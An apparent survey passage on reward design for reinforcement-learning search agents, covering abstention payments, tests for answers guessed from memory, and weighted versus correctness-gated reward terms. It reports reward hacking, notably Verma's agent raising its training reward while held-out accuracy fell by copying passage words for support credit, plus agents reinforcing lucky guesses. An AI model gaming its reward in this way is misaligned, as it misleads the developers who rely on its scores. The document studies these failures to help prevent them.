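With a reward of 0.05 for abstaining, a model maximises its expected reward by abstaining only when it has less than a 5% chance of being right. Without fine-tuning, however, the model collapsed completely into abstaining. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to abstaining being much easier than a multi-step search. GRPO's normalisation probably contributes too, because a weak model produces many groups with no correct answer.

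As with a very small search penalty, attempted answers may need to be right far more often than the expected reward implies before the average update makes the model more likely to attempt them. Fine-tuning makes the model more likely to reach that accuracy before it learns to abstain.

Zhang and colleagues' remedy is to set the payment separately for each question. They first estimate the probability $p$ that a model trained without any abstention reward gets the question right, with a minimum of 0.05. The basic payment for abstaining is then

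$$1-p^{\gamma}$$

At $\gamma=0.2$, the reward for abstaining is 0.45 on a question with a 5% success rate, 0.21 at 30% and 0.04 at 80%. Abstaining gives a higher reward than answering only when the chance of success is below about 25%. The program also lowers the reward for abstaining when the model abstains more often than expected from these estimates, and raises it when the model abstains less often.

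With this reward, the fine-tuned model's precision rose from 55.9% to 66.2%, while its accuracy fell from 55.2% to 52.9% and its abstentions rose to 19.2%. Over 1,000 questions, it would give about 157 fewer wrong answers and 23 fewer correct ones. For the model without fine-tuning, precision rose from 50.0% to 59.1% and accuracy fell from 49.3% to 45.9%, so the collapse no longer occurred.

Another approach adds unanswerable questions to the training data instead of changing the reward. When these made up 30% of the data, the model abstained on 52.2% of test questions if it started without fine-tuning and on 1.8% if it started with fine-tuning. The right mixture evidently depends on the starting model, which makes this method hard to control.

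Penalising wrong answers has the same problem with normalisation. *EchoSpec* gives a correct answer a reward of 1 if the retrieved passages include its supporting evidence, and less if they don't. Abstaining gets 1 if the corpus lacks the answer and 0 otherwise. Any other wrong answer gets $-\lambda$. With $\lambda=0.1$ and ordinary GRPO, the model abstained on 61–79% of answerable questions within 50 steps. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, changing $\lambda$ changed the model's behaviour predictably.

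### How to detect guessing

The simplest test is to disable search and measure accuracy. In *Think Big, Search Small* (2026), DeepSeek matched the reference answer on 36.65% of 3,869 benchmark questions without retrieval, and Qwen3-32B on 18.58%. The paper treats the higher score as a sign that the benchmarks overlap with DeepSeek's training data, though broader knowledge could also explain it. Some benchmarks hardly test strong models' ability to search. *CMASS* (2026) reports that one agent, Sol, answered 89.7% of HotpotQA questions correctly without search and 94.6% with it.

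How a test counts correct answers affects how much credit guessing can earn. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) found that one model could answer 44.5% of BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard web searches, without any tools. A question counted as solved if any of four attempts was right. A model with a 14% chance of being right on each attempt would score about 45% under this rule.

Multiple-choice questions also make guessing easier. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), chatbots correctly answered 51–61% of five-option questions about recent news without search, compared with 89–97% with search. If they guessed at random whenever they did not know the answer, they knew 39–51% of the answers without search. The share they knew is probably lower, because a model can often rule out implausible options.

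Accuracy without search shows what a model could answer from memory. It does not show where an answer came from when search was available. For that, a developer can also check whether each correct answer appears in the retrieved text:

| Correct answer with search on | Appears in the passages | Does not appear |
|---|---|---|
| Model also right without search | Memory or evidence | Probably memory |
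| Model wrong without search | Probably evidence | Lucky guess, or inferred from the passages |

Having the model answer the same question several times without search helps separate recall from guessing, since a model that knows the answer should be right nearly every time. The passage check doesn't work for yes/no questions or questions that require comparing two dates.

On long searches, correct answers without evidence seem to be rare. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) compared agents on 366 questions where some had retrieved the document containing the answer and others had not. Agents without it were correct only 2.2% of the time. This is good evidence against frequent blind guessing on such questions. It doesn't rule out agents thinking of the answer first and then searching for it, because they would also retrieve the document.

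*LiveBrowseComp* traced where the key information in each query first appeared. For every model tested, more than half of the queries used information that had first appeared in the model's own reasoning rather than in retrieved text. When a search returned evidence for the answer, the models used it in their next three rounds less than a third of the time.

In another test, *LiveBrowseComp* removed the evidence but left the search engine running. Six models then averaged 6.2%, compared with 26.1% without tools. The paper concludes that the agents mainly use search to confirm their own ideas. But the drop suggests that they don't simply ignore the passages they retrieve, since they would then have scored about as well as without tools. Instead, they dropped correct answers, perhaps because they found no support for them or because the remaining documents misled them.

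A developer can also replace the real answer with an invented one throughout the corpus. An agent that uses the documents it retrieves should report the invented answer, while one that relies on memory will give the real one. This distinguishes the two more clearly than removing documents does, although an agent may have good reason to distrust a claim that contradicts everything else it knows.

Questions about recent events don't require editing anything. The *LiveBrowseComp* benchmark has 335 questions that depend on obscure facts from the 90 days before it was built. Without search, every model scored below 2%. With search, scores were 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, although people needed similar effort for both. The drop suggests that memory contributes a lot to BrowseComp scores, but obscure recent facts may also be harder for the agents' search tools to find. Such a benchmark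 goes out of date as newer models learn its facts.

These tests examined finished agents without comparing them before and after reinforcement learning, so they do not show that an answer reward caused the behaviour. Verma's account of training a 4B search agent addresses the question more directly. He describes two versions with the same exact-match score, one that searched and based its answers on the results and another that answered from memory without searching. He also observes that a model can raise its F1 by guessing better. But he does not report search counts, grounding rates or any test on unfamiliar facts for the two versions. His attempt to measure the effect of removing a reward for grounded answers ran out of memory at around step 618.

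Verma's remedy was to log every rollout, including its queries, the documents it retrieved and whether they supported the answer. Correct answers that the documents didn't support could then be counted directly. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) made a similar count on science problems and found that 8.2% to 44.1% of frontier models' correct answers came from invalid shortcuts, including guesses. None of these studies reports the equivalent figure for a search agent before and after training on an answer reward.

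## Adding reward terms together or paying them only for correct answers

A developer who wants correct, evidence-based answers, few searches and valid tool calls needs several reward terms. There are three main ways to combine them. A weighted sum adds the secondary terms to the answer reward in every rollout. A correctness gate counts the secondary terms only when the answer is correct, or scales them by how correct it is. Staged training uses different terms at different points in training.

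### Two rollouts under each rule

Suppose the answer reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. One rollout gives a wrong answer but is tidy and cites its passages well, so its secondary terms total +0.8. Another gives the right answer but repeats a query and makes a malformed call, so its secondary terms total −0.4.

| Rule | Wrong but tidy | Right but untidy | Higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|
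| Weighted sum | 0.8 | 0.6 | Wrong |
| Gate that opens only for right answers | 0 | 0.6 | Right |
| First stage, secondary terms alone | 0.8 | −0.4 | Wrong |
| Second stage, answer alone | 0 | 1 | Right |

If the other three rollouts in the group get a reward of 0, GRPO with the summed reward gives the tidy wrong rollout an advantage of 1.49 and the correct one 0.92. With the gated reward, the correct rollout gets 2.0 and the other four get −0.5 each.

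The wrong rollout gets the higher total because the secondary terms differ by 1.2, which is more than the 1 point for a right answer. Halving their weights would change the rewards to 0.4 for the wrong rollout and 0.8 for the right one. A fully correct answer always gets a higher total than a completely wrong one if the secondary terms, added together, can never differ by 1 or more.

Even then, a sum can favour a less accurate policy. Suppose one policy is right 30% of the time and its secondary terms average 0.2, while another is right 20% of the time and its secondary terms average 0.4. Adding the terms gives the first policy 0.5 and the second 0.6. Counting the secondary terms only for correct answers gives them 0.36 and 0.28, if each policy's secondary average is the same on correct answers as it is overall.

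Gating the secondary terms on correctness limits this trade but doesn't rule it out. If a policy is right with probability $p$ and its secondary terms average $Q$ on correct answers, its expected reward is $p(1+Q)$. Under the gate, the tidier policy in the example would have a higher expected reward than the other if it was right more than 25.7% of the time, so the model could still lose over four points of accuracy in exchange for tidiness.

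### Changing the terms during training

Stages can run in either order. Song and colleagues rewarded searching and format first, deliberately allowing well-formatted rollouts with wrong answers to score highly, and rewarded answers afterwards. SAAS rewarded answers first and added its gated search penalty later.

When to introduce the secondary term depends on its purpose. A bonus for something the model never does has to come early, whereas a penalty on something it still has to learn should come late. Staging also works alongside a gate, as in SAAS. The main weakness of staging is that the developer has to choose when to switch.

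### A sum whose reward rose while accuracy fell

Verma describes what happened when he trained a 4B search agent on a weighted sum. Its reward was

$$R=F_1+w_g G-w_c C-w_r D-w_a M$$

where $G$ measures how well the retrieved passages support the answer, $C$ is the cost of tool calls, $D$ measures redundant queries and $M$ measures malformed calls. Only the first term depends on whether the answer is right. The program compared the answer's words with the passages to calculate $G$, so a wrong answer copied from a passage could score well.

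At step 500, the agent averaged about 26.8% exact match on held-out questions. By step 1000, the training reward had reached about 0.50, but held-out exact match had fallen to about 19.9%. About 88% of answers had support in the passages, and the agent made about one query per question. Training collapsed near step 1302, with very long outputs that hit the length limit. After Verma doubled the limit, training collapsed again at step 1416.

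He attributes the fall in accuracy to reward hacking, in which the model learned to search a lot and produce well-supported answers without getting them right. The figure of one query per question suggests a slightly different explanation. A model can search once and answer with words from the first passage, which earns the support reward and avoids nearly all the penalties. On a multi-hop question, that passage often contains only the first fact needed for the answer.

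The reward includes partial credit and bonuses that exact match leaves out, so the gap between 0.50 and 19.9% is not by itself evidence of hacking. It is more informative that the reward rose while exact match fell, though the fall may be partly noise. Early in the project, Verma evaluated checkpoints on about 36 questions per benchmark. If these scores come from sets of that size on six benchmarks, the 6.9-point drop is only about 1.7 standard errors.

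The cause of the collapse is less clear than the cause of the decline. He concludes that the structure of the reward was responsible, because raising the length limit didn't help. But that test only makes truncation a less likely cause. An unstable training algorithm could also have produced the long outputs, and one of his later runs added the reward terms together and didn't collapse.

### Multiplying the secondary terms by a gate

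His remedy was to keep the five terms but change how they combine:

$$R=F_1+F_1\,\sigma(F_1)\,\big(w_g G-w_c C-w_r D-w_a M\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The gate is F1 times its sigmoid. It has no trainable parameters.

| F1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | 0 | 0.052 | 0.172 | 0.311 | 0.468 | 0.731 |

A completely wrong answer now gets no reward for its citations. In the opening example, the tidy rollout with the wrong answer gets a reward of 0, and the untidy one with the right answer gets 1 − 0.731 × 0.4, or about 0.71.

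The sigmoid has little effect on the reward, because it only rises from 0.5 to 0.731 as F1 goes from 0 to 1. Multiplying the secondary terms by 0.6 times F1 would give similar rewards. The advantage of a smooth gate is that a partly correct answer can still earn some credit for good searching. Verma argues instead that a smooth gate is better because it keeps the reward differentiable, but policy-gradient training never differentiates the reward.

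The penalties also need a limit. If the secondary terms on a fully correct answer add up to less than −1.37, its total reward is negative, and a completely wrong answer gets a higher reward.

### What the gated agent achieved

The evidence that the gate improved accuracy is mixed. Verma reports an average exact match of 28.2% over six benchmarks for an agent trained with the gated reward, compared with 33.9% for the published 3B Search-R1 model. His agent scored higher on TriviaQA and HotpotQA but 25 points lower on PopQA. Two of its scores, 61.1% on TriviaQA and 33.3% on NQ, also appear in his account of a run that tested a new description of the search tool, so it is unclear how much the gate contributed to them.

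The best later version added Clip-Cov, a clipping rule meant to keep the policy from losing its randomness too quickly. It scored 66.7% on TriviaQA with about 36 test questions, but 55.6% and 44.0% in two evaluations with 500 questions. Its overall averages in those larger evaluations were 30.8% and 23.1%. Verma does not resolve the conflict between these results and claims only that this version ranked first among related versions.

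The range from 23.1% to 30.8% includes the 26.8% that the ungated agent had reached at step 500, so the scores don't show that gating raised the best accuracy the agent could reach. If the account is right, gating prevented the later decline, but only partly, since he also reports that the gated run with Clip-Cov peaked on the small evaluation and then got worse.

### Removing parts of the gated reward

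Verma then changed one part of the recipe at a time.

| Change | Outcome |
|---|---|
| F1 alone | Collapsed after repeated tool calls, and he stopped it near step 600 |
| All terms, but no gate | Survived, but did worse or declined |
| A constant gate | Worst of the four |
| No Clip-Cov | Survived, but progress was erratic and multi-hop results got worse |

The second row is the best test of the gate, and it suggests that gating improves what the agent learns but is not necessary to prevent training from collapsing. The earlier collapse with the weighted sum may therefore have needed a second cause, possibly the lack of Clip-Cov.

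The constant gate's result is puzzling. If the gate multiplied the secondary terms by the same number for right and wrong answers, the reward was still a weighted sum, with different weights. It should then have produced results similar to those without a gate, unless the weights matter more than Verma suggests or the difference came from chance.

In the F1 run, the agent sent many redundant queries without becoming more accurate. He attributes this to the missing cost penalty, but the run also lacked the terms for support, redundancy and malformed calls. He had not finished testing these terms separately. He paused the run without the cost penalty at about step 250 and had not started the run without the redundancy penalty.

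He attributes the collapse to a lack of variety in the training signal. When F1 is the only reward term, rollouts with the same F1 get the same reward, whereas a reward with several terms can still give them different scores. With a gate, the extra terms help only when the answers are at least partly correct. If all five answers in a group are right, differences in their searches and citations still affect the reward, but if all five have an F1 of 0, the gate removes those differences too.

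This report comes from one practitioner working on a small budget, and its ablation table describes outcomes in words instead of scores. He calculates that, with a standard deviation of five points between seeds, reliably showing a five-point difference takes about 16 seeds per version, and a two-point difference takes about 99. His account is useful evidence of what can go wrong when reward terms are added together, but weak evidence of how much it helps in general to give them only for correct answers.

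### Putting every term on the same scale

Normalising each reward term separately within the group and then adding the results can give a trivial difference as much influence as a correct answer. A developer might do this to avoid choosing weights. Suppose that only the first of five rollouts is correct, and that the second has a slightly better redundancy score than the other four, which tie. After normalisation, the first gets 2.0 for correctness and −0.5 for redundancy, while the second gets −0.5 and 2.0. Both total 1.5, even if the redundancy scores differed by just 0.01.

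Verma tried four versions of this approach, and none did better than the gated reward. One crashed or became unstable and another ran out of memory, so not all four failures are evidence against the idea. Wang, Dai and colleagues also normalised information gain and the answer reward separately, and reported higher accuracy. Separate normalisation may work when both terms measure progress towards the answer, but it is risky when one of them mostly measures tidiness.

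### Opposite failures in a judge that searches

A cleaner comparison comes from a related task. Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *OPENREWARD*, trained a 7B model to judge which of two long answers is better. The judge can search Wikipedia, scientific papers or medical literature before it decides. They trained it by GRPO on about 27,000 pairs with the reward

$$R=R_{\text{EM}}+\lambda\,\operatorname{sign}(R_{\text{EM}})\,R_{\text{tool}}$$

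$R_{\text{EM}}$ is 1 if the judge picks the better answer and 0 otherwise, $R_{\text{tool}}$ rewards a suitable choice of tool, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. The tool reward counts only when the verdict is correct.

| Reward | Result |
|---|---|
| Correct verdict alone | Little tool use, shorter responses and lower accuracy |
| Tool reward added without a gate | Excessive searching in training and testing |
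| Gated tool reward, $\lambda$ doubled to 1 | No significant change in accuracy |

The first result differs from that of Tang and colleagues, whose search agents searched for almost everything when only the answer earned reward. The task probably explains the difference. A judge choosing between two answers is right half the time by guessing, and style can help it do better. Hu and colleagues trained another judge on the same pairs without tools, and it reached 68% accuracy. Skipping the search therefore reduces accuracy less here than on an open question.

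The judging task in this comparison also suits a gate, which gives the tool reward only for correct answers. Because there are two possible verdicts, even an untrained judge is correct often enough to learn from the tool reward. A weak search agent that answers 5% of questions correctly would qualify for that reward far less often.

The ungated version may also have differed from the gated one by penalizing some tool choices, since the paper describes the tool reward as 0 or 1 but gives the ungated total a range of −0.5 to 1.5. The result still supports the view that an unconditional reward for tool use can cause over-search, but it may not isolate the effect of the gate.

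### Where a correctness gate fails

If all five rollouts in a group have an F1 of 0, a gate gives each a reward of 0, however well or badly it searched, so GRPO learns nothing from the group. Unlike a format floor, a gate doesn't reinforce well-formatted wrong answers, but it also removes the penalties from wrong rollouts, so one with 20 redundant searches gets the same reward as one that searched carefully and narrowly missed.

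Verma accepts this limit and says a gate addresses reward hacking, not the problem of a model that starts with no successes. For such a model, he suggests fine-tuning on recorded examples first, giving partial credit, or starting with easier questions. LexiHorizon's gated bonus has the same limit, since a wholly wrong answer earns no credit for effort.

The gate also depends on how well the answer score measures correctness. With exact match, "President Barack Obama" would close the gate when the reference is "Barack Obama", and the model would get nothing for good evidence. F1 can instead reward a wrong answer. "Michelle Obama" has an F1 of 0.5, which opens Verma's gate to 0.311. If that answer is tidy and its secondary terms total +0.8, its reward is 0.75, which is higher than the 0.71 for the fully correct but untidy answer.

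The gate therefore fails in the comparison it was designed for. Opening it only when F1 is 1 would restore the intended order, with rewards of 0.5 and 0.6, but would give less guidance to a model that is rarely fully correct. A model judge would avoid this error, but a judge that accepts empty answers would open the gate for those too.

Paying the extra terms only for correct answers can also reinforce lucky guesses. Suppose one rollout guesses the correct answer without searching, while four others search sensibly but misread the evidence and score 0. The guess gets an advantage of 2.0, the same as under the answer reward alone. A support reward can help only if another rollout is also correct. With a support reward of 0.3 and a penalty of 0.05 per search, a correct answer backed by two searches would score 1.15 under the sigmoid gate, compared with 1 for the guess.

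One alternative is to give the answer reward only if the evidence passes a test, so that a correct answer without support gets no reward. Verma sketches this arrangement in a diagram as a way to stop a model from guessing from memory, but it would also make the model search for facts it can reliably recall.

### A habit that no term paid for

Gates and weights affect only the terms a developer puts in the reward. In the run where Xu and colleagues saw reasoning tags multiply before a collapse, the reward was exact match alone, so there was no tag term to gate.

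Xu and colleagues suggest that PPO credited the tags for correct answers they had not helped produce. If the tags happen to be more common in successful rollouts for a while, training makes them even more common.

The main evidence is the correlation of 0.43 between tags and reward just before the collapse. If that correlation was calculated from one average per step, its 95% interval runs from about −0.27 to 0.83, which includes zero. The prompt change is more informative because dropping the request for written reasoning made training more stable and slightly raised accuracy. Removing the opportunity for a useless behavior can be simpler than penalizing it, because a penalty adds another reward term to balance.

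### Terms that have to count whatever the answer

Some behaviour matters even when the answer is wrong or the request has no correct answer. In *SafeSearch*, Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025) found that search agents given harmful requests produced harmful output up to twice as often as the same models without search, and up to three times as often after training for accuracy. Unsafe search queries were associated with more harmful answers, because the agent could combine the retrieved details into a response that the original model would have refused.

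Their training mixes ordinary questions with harmful requests. Exact match and a small format penalty determine the reward on the ordinary questions. On the harmful requests, a model judge scores the final response, and each of the first $K$ queries earns

$$\eta^{\,t-1}v(q_t),\qquad v(q_t)=\begin{cases}+q_{\text{pos}} & \text{if query } q_t \text{ is safe}\\ -q_{\text{neg}} & \text{if it is unsafe}\end{cases}$$

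where $t$ is the query's position and $\eta$ reduces the weight of later queries. The program adds this reward whether the final response is safe or not.

If the score for queries counted only when the final response was safe, an agent that sent an unsafe query and then gave a harmful response would lose nothing for the query, even though unsafe queries do the most damage in that case. Zhan and colleagues argue that scoring only the final response is not enough to teach the model which searches are safe.

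They do use a gate for format, but it blocks only positive credit, so a badly formatted response earns nothing for being helpful but still gets the full penalty if it is harmful. Other terms could work the same way, with the gate applied to bonuses but not to penalties for serious faults.

They also trained on mixed data rather than in stages, citing earlier work in which training for usefulness first and safety second made models safer but often less useful. In their experiments, the full method reduced a 7B model's harmful output by more than 90% across three test sets, while the model's accuracy on ordinary questions stayed comparable to that of an agent trained only for accuracy. Their ablations suggest that the query reward contributed to the safety gain and helped preserve accuracy. A model judge measured the harm, so the agent may partly have learned that judge's preferences.

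The reward for safe queries also gives the agent a small incentive to search more. If $\eta$ were 0.5 and a safe query earned 0.1 before discounting, three harmless but pointless queries would earn a total of 0.175. The discount and the limit on rewarded queries keep this incentive small, and it applies only to the harmful requests.

A more practical reason to leave format outside the correctness gate is that the model has to produce valid calls before it can answer correctly. *Knowledge-to-Verification* (2026), which trains models on specialist subjects such as law and medicine, rewards good reasoning only when the answer is correct but rewards format either way. Verma's search agent applied its penalty for malformed calls only when the answer was correct. In later advice on agents that complete tasks on websites, he recommends always penalizing invalid actions, unsafe actions and loops,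 and keeping the gate for bonuses such as those for efficiency.

Penalties for malformed or unsafe queries that apply whether or not the answer is correct can discourage searching, just as a direct penalty for searching does, because a rollout with no searches can't contain a bad query. A developer who adds such penalties should check that the model hasn't reduced them just by searching less.
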